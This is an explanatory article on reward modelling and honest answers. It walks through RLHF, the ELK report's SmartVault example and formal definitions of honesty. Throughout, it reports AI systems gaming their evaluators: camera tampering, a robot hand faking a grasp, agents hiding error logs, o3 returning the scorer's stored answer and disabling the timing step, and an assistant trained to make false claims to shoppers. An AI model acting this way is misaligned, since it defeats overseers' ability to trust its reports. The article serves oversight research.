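# Reward modelling and honest answers: from what an AI system knows to what people prefer

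## Rewards learned from human judgement

Reward modelling trains an AI system using a score that a second model has learned from human judgements. Developers use it for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. The score depends on what the judges saw, and a capable system may have information about the results of its actions that they lack. One proposed remedy is to train the system to answer questions about those results honestly, and to take its answers into account when scoring its behaviour.

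### Why developers learn the score from people

Reward modelling builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a number called the reward signal for each attempt, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and nothing otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After many attempts, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. The programmer only had to specify which temperatures count as success, not how to reach them.

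A programmer can specify a thermostat's goal in one line of code, but cannot do the same for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses these two tasks to motivate learned rewards. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "clean" in those terms. A programmer can write an approximation, but the robot will then maximise the approximation even where doing so doesn't make the table clean.

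A team from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip in two ways, once with a hand-written reward and once with a reward learned from human judgements. The hand-written reward, printed in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), multiplied a measure of backward roll by a weighted sum that included the robot's height. It took two hours to write. The learned reward came from about 900 judgements, which took one person under an hour. Both robots flipped, but the one trained with the learned reward did so more elegantly.

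A year later Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the technique into a general research programme. They proposed separating learning what to achieve, through a reward model, from learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning. They explicitly assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Someone who could never program a backflip, for example, can still tell a good one from a bad one. They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a bare "yes" gives the judge almost nothing to evaluate, and checking it can take as much work as finding the answer.

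### The training loop

The loop starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Developers give it a prompt and sample two responses, A and B, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

A person then reads both responses and marks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, the responses were one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair. They could also mark the two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than they gave absolute scores.

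Next the developers fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r. The link between that number and the person's choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the person chooses A, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.27, which is 1.31. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise the average penalty over all the collected comparisons.

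Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. A high reward therefore means only that people would probably pick this response over the alternatives they were shown, not that it is good. The formula also treats inconsistent choices as chance. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for more chance than the formula does, because raters make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. They assumed that one answer in ten was random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice at or below 95%.

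In the last step, developers train the original model against the reward model. The model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, to limit over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. They then collect fresh comparisons and repeat the process, because early comparisons alone may not be enough. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

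The loop is attractive because it needs little human time. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of those trained on the true reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. On one of them, Q*bert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing to judge. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so the comparison with the true reward is approximate, but the saving in labour is so large that this matters little.

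In 2022, OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a general-purpose language model. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, and later trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

In 2026 the reward for a leading model usually comes from several sources. Programs check answers in mathematics and code. For open-ended tasks, a language model judges responses by comparing them, as in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), or by grading them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced a reward model that outputs a single number with a judge that uses rubrics, and needed only a small set of human annotations. Developers often document such practices only in part, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

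The evaluator is the person, model or procedure that supplies the judgement that sets the reward. Replacing a contractor with a language model makes evaluation faster and cheaper, but does not by itself give the evaluator more information about what happened.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, isolates that limit with a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves, and a camera watches the room. The building has many moving parts that can stop a robbery in the right combination, but the combinations are too complicated for people to work out, so an AI system operates the parts.

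The system chooses its actions in four stages:

1. A predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and produces the footage that the camera would record if the system followed the plan.
2. People watch predicted footage from a range of plans and judge whether the result looks good.
3. A reward model learns to predict those judgements.
4. A search procedure runs through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage scores highest.

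People can follow a plan such as closing a door, but not the long plans that would defeat a skilled thief. In this design, they judge the predicted result rather than the plan, in line with the assumption that outcomes are easier to evaluate than actions.

The human judges see only video, so they can't check whether the real diamond is still there. One plan might leave a fake on the pedestal. Another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one has been stolen. Suppose the predicted video from the tampering plan is identical to the video from a plan that works. The reward model scores only the video, so it gives both plans the same score, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly a 50% chance that a person prefers the honest plan. More comparisons of the same two videos can't distinguish the plans. If the faked video looks slightly better, a thorough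 search will select the tampering plan, even if nothing in the system intends to deceive anyone.

A simple version of this already occurred in OpenAI's 2017 experiments, when a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. On video this looked like a grasp, although the hand held nothing. The researchers noticed the trick and understood it, so they were able to fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

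More cameras would help the SmartVault's owner in the same way, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it sensible to install them, but they object to relying on them. A sufficiently elaborate plan could defeat every sensor. A human inspector who visits the vault is in effect one more sensor, and a plan could incapacitate the inspector and then forge the inspection report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu chose to work on the worst case, and their example doesn't show how often real systems would find such plans. It shows only that nothing built into a search for good-looking footage, carried far enough, would make it stop at accurate footage.

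Their alternative starts from the predictor. To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow take account of the tampering, so its internal computation contains information that the evaluator cannot access. The report calls this information latent knowledge, and calls the problem of training a system to report it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. An evaluator who could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer (one that matches what the system itself takes to be most likely) could reject the tampering plan without understanding how the tampering worked. But the answer is a bare yes or no, the kind of output that Leike and colleagues listed as hard to evaluate, and people who cannot tell whether the diamond is there cannot check it.

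### Missing facts and mistaken valuation

In the faked footage case, the reward was wrong because the evaluator didn't know what the plan did and would have rejected it if they had. A simple test for this kind of error is to tell the evaluator what happened and see whether the verdict changes.

A reward can also be wrong through mistaken valuation, where the evaluators know all the relevant facts but the score still fails to reflect what people want. Suppose two plans both keep the diamond safe, but one does so by locking a cleaner inside the vault overnight. Evaluators with a full and accurate account of both may still approve that plan because their instructions mentioned only the diamond, or because the account didn't mention the cleaner until its last line. They may also disagree about how much a night in a vault matters, and the reward model will have to fit one number to their conflicting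 answers.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give general reasons to expect such failures. People's choices depart systematically from their interests, for instance by shifting with the framing of a question or weighing losses more heavily than gains. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random error, which averages out as comparisons accumulate. If most evaluators share a bias, however, more data only trains the reward model to reproduce it more exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale, so a person may have no settled preference between two outcomes. The 2017 experiments handled such cases by leaving out every pair of clips that a rater had marked as impossible to compare, but the fitted reward model still gave both clips a score and so ranked them.

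Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the target and instead align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. One can accept their diagnosis without accepting that conclusion. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had ruled out of scope the related questions of whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

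*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction between errors by the judge and limits in the rubric itself. When the rubric is limited, strong judges who use it favour responses that strong judges without it rate as worse overall. The two distinctions match only partly, since a judge can have all the facts and still misapply a criterion. Even so, a better-informed judge will not fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing.

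The two problems need different remedies. The sections below cover missing facts first and valuation second, because an evaluator who believes the diamond is still on its pedestal has not yet had the chance to value its loss, correctly or incorrectly.

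## What makes an answer honest

An evaluator who asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal can hold the answer to three different standards. A truthful answer matches the facts. An honest answer matches what the system itself takes to be most likely. A judged-to-be-true answer matches what the evaluator would conclude from the evidence they can see. Usually one answer meets all three standards, but each pair can come apart:

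| What happened | Truthful answer | Honest answer | Judged-to-be-true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief took the diamond and faked the footage, and the system's prediction takes account of the fake | No | No | Yes |
| A thief left a copy so good that it fools the system as well as the evaluator | No | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is safe, but the system mistakes a flicker in the footage for a theft | Yes | No | Yes |

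Honest answers help most in the case of the faked footage, because the system has information that the evaluator lacks. They don't help with the perfect copy, because there the system has no better information than the evaluator.

Early definitions required only that a system avoid certain statements. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A system that says nothing meets both definitions, and a truthful system need not be knowledgeable, as the AI researcher Owain Evans points out. But an evaluator who has to score a plan needs the system to answer. Evans also calls truthfulness demanding, because even the best experts sometimes say false things. Any system can be honest, however little it knows, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues note in *The Impossibility of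 Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

Tests of language models have often confused honesty with accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated them by asking 30 models about the same facts twice, once neutrally and once with a prompt that pressured them to lie. They counted the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answer, regardless of the facts. To measure accuracy, they compared the neutral answer with the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that a test of factual accuracy can't replace a test of honesty.

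### A formal definition

Friedl and colleagues define these ideas precisely using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose nodes are variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room and what the camera shows. Arrows show which variables influence which, and probabilities describe how. One diagram, the true model, represents how the world works, and another, the agent's model, represents how the AI system takes it to work.

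A question names a variable Y, and the agent answers with a value y after observing some evidence o. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P_agent(Y = y given o) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ given o)

where P_agent is the probability according to the agent's own model. In other words, the honest answer is the agent's best guess.

Their example is a football referee who must decide whether a player was offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. Suppose half of all close calls are offside. When a linesman flags, the referee's probability of offside is 99%, so "offside" is the honest call, although it will be false one time in a hundred. But the honest call depends on the referee's whole model, not just the latest evidence. If only one close call in 200 were offside, the probability of offside after a flag would be about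 33%, and the honest call would be "onside".

A second referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes. His model has no arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report, so the report doesn't change his mind. The linesmen in fact never err, and when they correctly call a goal onside, he rules it out. Like the first referee, he is honest but wrong, though his error comes from a bad model rather than bad information. If he had allowed the goal against his own belief, his call would have been truthful but dishonest.

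This definition ignores the agent's confidence, so a system that considers the diamond 51% likely to be safe gives the same answer as one that considers it 99.9% likely. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question can also ask for a probability or an expected value, and that honesty would then need a different definition. The choice can greatly affect a reward. If a plan has a 60% chance of injuring nobody and a 40% chance of injuring ten guards, the best guess for the number of injuries is zero, but the expected number is four.

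### When honest answers are also true

Theorem 4.1 of the same paper gives conditions under which an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. One condition is that the agent's observations settle the question. For any evidence that can occur, exactly one value of Y must be the most likely under the true model, and that value must be correct with probability 1, so linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet the condition.

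The agent must also be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. Regret must stay below some threshold under every shift in how the environment behaves. For example, a weather-reporting system would have to keep giving good answers after its wind gauge jammed at zero. The theorem guarantees that such a threshold exists whenever the observations determine the answer to the question.

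The proof builds on an earlier result by two of the co-authors, Richens and Everitt. They showed that an agent with a small regret δ under all such shifts must have learned a model whose probabilities differ from the true ones by at most a constant times δ. Friedl and colleagues use the diagram to derive a similar bound for the probability of Y given the evidence. The true model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. If Cδ is below one half, the agent's model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other, so the agent's best guess is correct.

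The theorem also inherits restrictions from the earlier result, and even under these it holds only for almost all environments. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning anything about it. The agent's decision also must not affect anything else that influences its reward. A weather reporter fits this condition better than the SmartVault, where answers affect which plan the system carries out. The condition on observations is strict too, because few predictions about the future are certain. The theorem therefore supports trusting the honest answers of a very capable system on matters that its evidence settles. It doesn't show how to make the system honest, which is the problem that the paper's impossibility theorems concern and a later section covers.

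### What it means for a system to know something

Friedl and colleagues can give an exact definition of honesty because they assume that the agent has a probability for every variable. Nobody can simply read such probabilities off a neural network. Christiano and colleagues set a less exact requirement, that the system should not give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer is better. They list informal criteria for recognising such cases.

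Suppose the system answers that the diamond is safe. For a critic to show that it knew otherwise, the question must be plainly about something in the world, and the two answers must differ greatly. Whether the diamond is there must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The system must also have learned how people use words such as "diamond" and "room" well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases.

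The remaining criteria concern the system's task and its computation. The best prediction must depend on whether the diamond is there. Some feature of the computation must reliably track the diamond's presence, and this tracking must be part of why the system predicts well. Finally, the system's output in this case must be much more accurate given that the diamond is gone than it would have been if the diamond were still there, and the same feature must account for the difference. A predictor that correctly predicts faked footage by inferring how the thief faked it would meet all these criteria.

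Christiano and colleagues regard the criteria as strong evidence of knowledge when all of them are met. They don't claim that knowledge requires all of them, or that anyone can test for them in an arbitrary network. They offer no formal definition and don't expect one until someone has solved the problem. They proceed without one because the training methods they examined already fail in cases where it seems clear that the system knew better, so a sharper definition would not fix any of them. Such cases are a sound basis for rejecting a method but a weaker basis for accepting one, because approval would rest on people's intuitions about what a network knew.

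A more basic objection is that a language model may have no clear belief about a question, and so nothing to be honest about. Its answers can change with the wording of a question, and its decisions can conflict with the probabilities it states. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by asking a model each neutral question several times and recording "no belief" when the answers conflicted.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how far the objection holds. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including a stated probability and decisions with various stakes. They then used some of the outputs to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief,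 and used that number to predict the other outputs.

For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other outputs together. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to decide differently when the researchers presented the same stakes as a bet, but the strongest models largely did not.

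These results make it reasonable to say that a capable model has beliefs, at least on yes-or-no questions like these. But a belief may be specific to a single run of the model. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated came from which line of reasoning they had followed. An evaluator may therefore get an honest answer from one run that another run would honestly contradict.

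Consistency also can't show whose belief the outputs express. An evaluation simulator, Friedl and colleagues' term for a system that always gives the answer its evaluator believes, would be just as consistent as an honest system. Christiano and colleagues' criteria avoid this problem by requiring a link between the system's computation and the world.

### The world, the system's conduct and its internal states

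The question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is about the outside world. To answer it honestly, the part of the system that produces answers needs access to what the predictor has computed about the room, but it doesn't need any representation of itself.

The question "Did you disable the camera?" is about the system's own conduct. To answer honestly, the system needs a record of its actions and an understanding of their effects, because a plan made up of thousands of small motor commands may contain no single step called "disable the camera". People can sometimes check the answer against logs.

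The questions "Were you trying to fool us?" and "How sure are you?" are about internal states. For such questions, the system needs some process that tracks its own computation, and outsiders have much less to check the answers against. A later section describes experiments on introspection that test whether current models have this kind of access to their own computation.

A system can be honest about the world even if it cannot describe its own states. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, since one describes the weather and the other describes the speaker, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, follow the usual explanation that people who assert something vouch for believing it. The language models they tested also went by a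 speaker's belief when choosing what she could assert, even when her evidence pointed the other way. Someone who says "It is raining" thus vouches for a belief without describing it, and a system can do the same when it reports that the diamond is gone.

Answers about the world matter most for a reward signal. As Christiano and colleagues point out, evaluators who learn that the footage is false can reject the plan without knowing anything else about the system's mental state. Conduct matters when people object to the means as well as the result, but many of these objections also depend on facts about the world. For example, an evaluator worried about the cleaner in the vault can ask whether anyone is locked inside. Questions about the system's aims matter more for predicting what it will do in other situations.

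### Narrow questions

Some questions have no clear answer even for someone who knows everything that happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrate on narrow questions, which people already understand and which anyone who knew the facts could answer unambiguously. They set aside more ambitious questions that depend on borderline definitions or on concepts people lack. They mainly want to find out whether things look normal for the usual reasons or because someone has arranged for them to look that way.

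Suppose someone gets up from a chair and asks a minute later whether it is still the same chair. The system might represent the room as constantly changing physical fields, but if nobody has touched the chair, the honest answer is still yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why it looks the same. If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, the answer is no. If someone has replaced it one small piece at a time, "Is it the same chair?" may have no definite answer, but the answer to "Has it just been standing there untouched?" is no.

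Asking about an object's history also helps when an AI system has made a strawberry from scratch. Whether the object is really a strawberry isn't a narrow question, because the answer depends on which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. The evaluator can instead ask the narrow question of whether it grew on a strawberry plant, and the honest answer is no. If the system built a plant first, the evaluator can ask where that plant came from, and continue back to plants that existed before the system did anything unusual. If the full history is beyond human understanding, Christiano and colleagues would accept the system saying so.

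Miasma is a harder case because the people asking are wrong about the world. They believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the system's model contains viruses. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the system to answer yes if the guests had caught flu, because the pattern people attribute to miasma has a real cause. They would want it to answer no if someone had poisoned the guests. But they consider the concept too poor to give clear answers, and would not count a mistake here against a training method. "Was miasma present?" is therefore not a narrow question, although "Did someone poison the guests?" is.

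Christiano and colleagues' treatment of undetectable machines in neurons is less convincing. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced his neurons. People would put his choice down to chance, and Christiano and colleagues accept that answer, treating the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would have a definite explanation for this, that he learned the answer at school, but it would be plainly false if a machine had replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts.

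Yet Alice could ask whether there are machines in Bob's brain. She understands the question, and anyone who knew the facts would answer yes, so the question is narrow by the definition. Christiano and colleagues don't require a solution to reveal the machines, arguing that people may lack the concepts involved. But people do have the concepts needed to understand the machines as described, even if they may lack them for some future technologies. The exemption also means that machines that slightly influenced a person's decisions could go unreported. A later section covers whether narrow questions are enough despite such gaps.

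### When the system's concepts differ from ours

Miasma is an example of ontology mismatch, in which the concepts in a system's model do not match the ones people use. Some mismatches are easy to resolve. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people track the diamond with a single variable, whose values include "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A short program could find the points where the diamond is and look up which human category they belong to. A question-answerer that converts the system's model into human terms in this way is called a direct translator.

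Other mismatches may be much harder to bridge. A system might forecast events using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about computations that people wouldn't recognise as using concepts at all, and they think large language models may already do some of their processing this way. They can't specify in general what a correct translation would be, and they have no precise argument that one always exists.

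Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true model, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Without that assumption, their definition of honesty may not apply. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to Y, the agent has no most probable value of Y to report. It may still be able to give a judged-to-be-true answer, because that only requires predicting what people would say.

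## Why a reward signal needs to know what the system knows

The argument for using a system's latent knowledge to score its behaviour has four premises:

1. The reward follows the evaluator's judgement.
2. Evaluators can judge only from what they observe and understand.
3. Training favours whatever scores well, including outcomes that only look good.
4. The system often represents the difference between a good outcome and one that only looks good.

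If all four premises hold, evaluators could correct the score by finding out what the system represents. The first is true by the definition of an evaluator. The other three are claims about people and AI systems, and they hold better in some settings than others.

### Two plans for the SmartVault

Suppose the SmartVault's search procedure is choosing between two plans. Plan A tries to protect the diamond and succeeds with probability 0.90. When it fails, the camera shows an empty pedestal. Plan B steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the picture convinces the evaluators with probability 0.99. The evaluators award one point when they believe the diamond is safe and zero otherwise.

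| | Chance that the diamond is safe | Expected reward from footage alone | Expected reward with an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

When evaluators judge by the footage alone, the search chooses plan B. Better protection would not change this unless it worked more than 99% of the time. In the last column, the evaluators also ask the system "Is the diamond there?" for each outcome, and award the point only if the footage looks right and the answer is yes. If the system knows where the diamond is and answers honestly, plan B earns nothing.

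With only two plans, even an unreliable question-answerer would be enough. If it reported the theft in a fraction q of cases, plan B's expected reward would be 0.99 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.90 once q exceeds about 9%. A search through millions of plans needs a more reliable one, because the search will favour any theft that the answers fail to reveal.

If the evaluators ask in advance whether plan A will work, they should ask for a probability, because an honest best guess of "yes" would give plan A the full point even if the system were unsure.

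### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what training teaches when evaluators see only part of the outcome. In their model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s), but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief B(s′ given o), which assigns a probability to each sequence s′ that might have produced the log. They then compare logs using the Bradley–Terry formula, and score each log by the average value of the sequences they consider possible:

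G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ given o) × G(s′)

If each sequence always produces the same log, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons recovers G_obs up to a constant. It therefore selects the policy (the way of choosing actions) with the highest average apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, both by comparing the trained policy with a truly best one. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it by more on average than they do the best policy, and its apparent value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it by less, but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was sound, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove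 that if the trained policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not maximise apparent value, the trained policy shows at least one of the two faults.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages. Installing both is worth 11, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because people dislike concealment, and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

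If the log ends after the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. An evaluator who considers these equally likely gives this log an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the value of a visible failure.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

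Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Training would favor normal logging only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a failure had occurred when the log was silent.

Suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite fault. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the evaluator than silence. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated evaluators, the agents made both mistakes as predicted.

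Lang and colleagues assume in their model that evaluators average over possibilities correctly and make only random errors in their choices. They consider this optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The gap between apparent and true value would close if evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but such evaluators would hardly need to observe the system at all.

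### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Developers could also model the evaluators' mistakes instead of the system's knowledge. When evaluators approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, they showed that they valued grasping. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the approval as support for a real grasp rather than for a hand hovering in front of the camera.

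A second theorem by Lang and colleagues shows how far this can go. Suppose developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. A value function G̃ then fits all the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation, and it must come from some way of assigning rewards to individual states. If only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which never changes which policy is best. Otherwise some of what the evaluator values is missing from the feedback, and collecting more of it will not help.

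In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, their choices reveal only the average of the two values, which is 11. The true value is 11 in both cases, but values of 1 for normal logging and 21 for suppression have the same average, so they fit every comparison just as well and would reward suppression.

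Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their examples with simulated evaluators. It produced the best policy in three of them. Under the theory, the feedback should have left the values ambiguous in one of those three, and they attributed that success to luck. In the fourth version, the CUDA case with even odds, the agent kept hiding errors.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how firmly the hand seems to hold the ball, because nobody forms beliefs about every state of a computer. They show that feedback determines the true values if linear combinations of the evaluator's beliefs about different observations cover every feature combination that can occur. Developers don't need to know exactly which features a person uses. They can use a richer set if a linear translation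 turns it into the person's own features in a way that fits the person's beliefs, and if the richer model itself leaves no ambiguity.

This theory has not yet been tested in experiments, and developers would still need facts about the outcome. Once they know that people value a grasped ball, they still have to find out whether a particular attempt succeeded. People may also be unable to compute the features that matter, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct. Lang and Forré suggest building the richer model from a large pretrained network, so their approach would also draw on what a network represents.

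### Does the system know the difference?

Honest answers can correct a reward only if the system has the information the reward lacks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives direct evidence that some systems do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The model wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the step needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. But on some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

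Agents probably also take some shortcuts despite knowing what the user wanted. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut to a high score, and their average cheating rates ranged from 21% to 76%. When the prompt included a rule about valid solutions, the rate fell from 62% to 38% for GPT-5.4, but only from 79% to 73% for the Claude Opus model. These figures are weaker evidence than o3's answers, because an agent can break a rule without realising it.

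*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how rewarding an assistant for satisfying users affects whether it reports what it knows. The assistant, a small language model called Llama-3-8b, helped people shop using a table of product features, while the customers could see only prices. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature blank, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

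Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. These estimates stayed much closer to the facts than the model's claims did, which suggests that it had stopped reporting what it knew rather than become confused. Training rewarded immediate satisfaction, so the exact rates don't carry over to systems trained differently. Honest reports would help most with the product that lacked the feature. Where the table was blank, an honest assistant would say that it didn't know.

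Other failures come from ignorance. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models for changing people's beliefs, regardless of how they did it, and found substantially more misaligned behaviour. Some of the models' fabricated claims were deceptive, but others were hallucinations, which a model doesn't know are false. Asking the model for an honest answer would expose the deceptive claims but not the hallucinations.

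*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined an earlier experiment that seemed to show a system persuading people without being right. A language model read a story, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. After training with a reward model, its arguments convinced more people but its answers were no more accurate. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding convincing.

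They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made smaller fixes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model showed no such trade-off even with the shortened stories, so missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They tested only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. Still, the large gain from restoring the story supports the second premise. The fourth premise failed in the original set-up because a model that had not read the relevant passage had no hidden answer to report.

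### Adding sensors

If evaluators see too little, an obvious remedy is to show them more. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem that remains when a system can fool several sensors at once. One of its four datasets turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. In each program, a vault holds a diamond, and lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" act on it. Three measurements then check the vault's contents for shine, for hardness and for the word "Diamond" in a printed description.

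In one program, the protector's code places a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault and rewrites the functions that report shine and produce the description. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three measurements come out positive.

Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to use the models' internal activity to tell real diamonds from fakes. The training data included simple programs in which they could rule out tampering, and harder ones with no label showing whether the diamond was really there. One method learned to recognise cases where the measurements contradicted each other, on the theory that inconsistent measurements have often been tampered with. The researchers then used it to look for the same signs in cases where all the measurements agreed.

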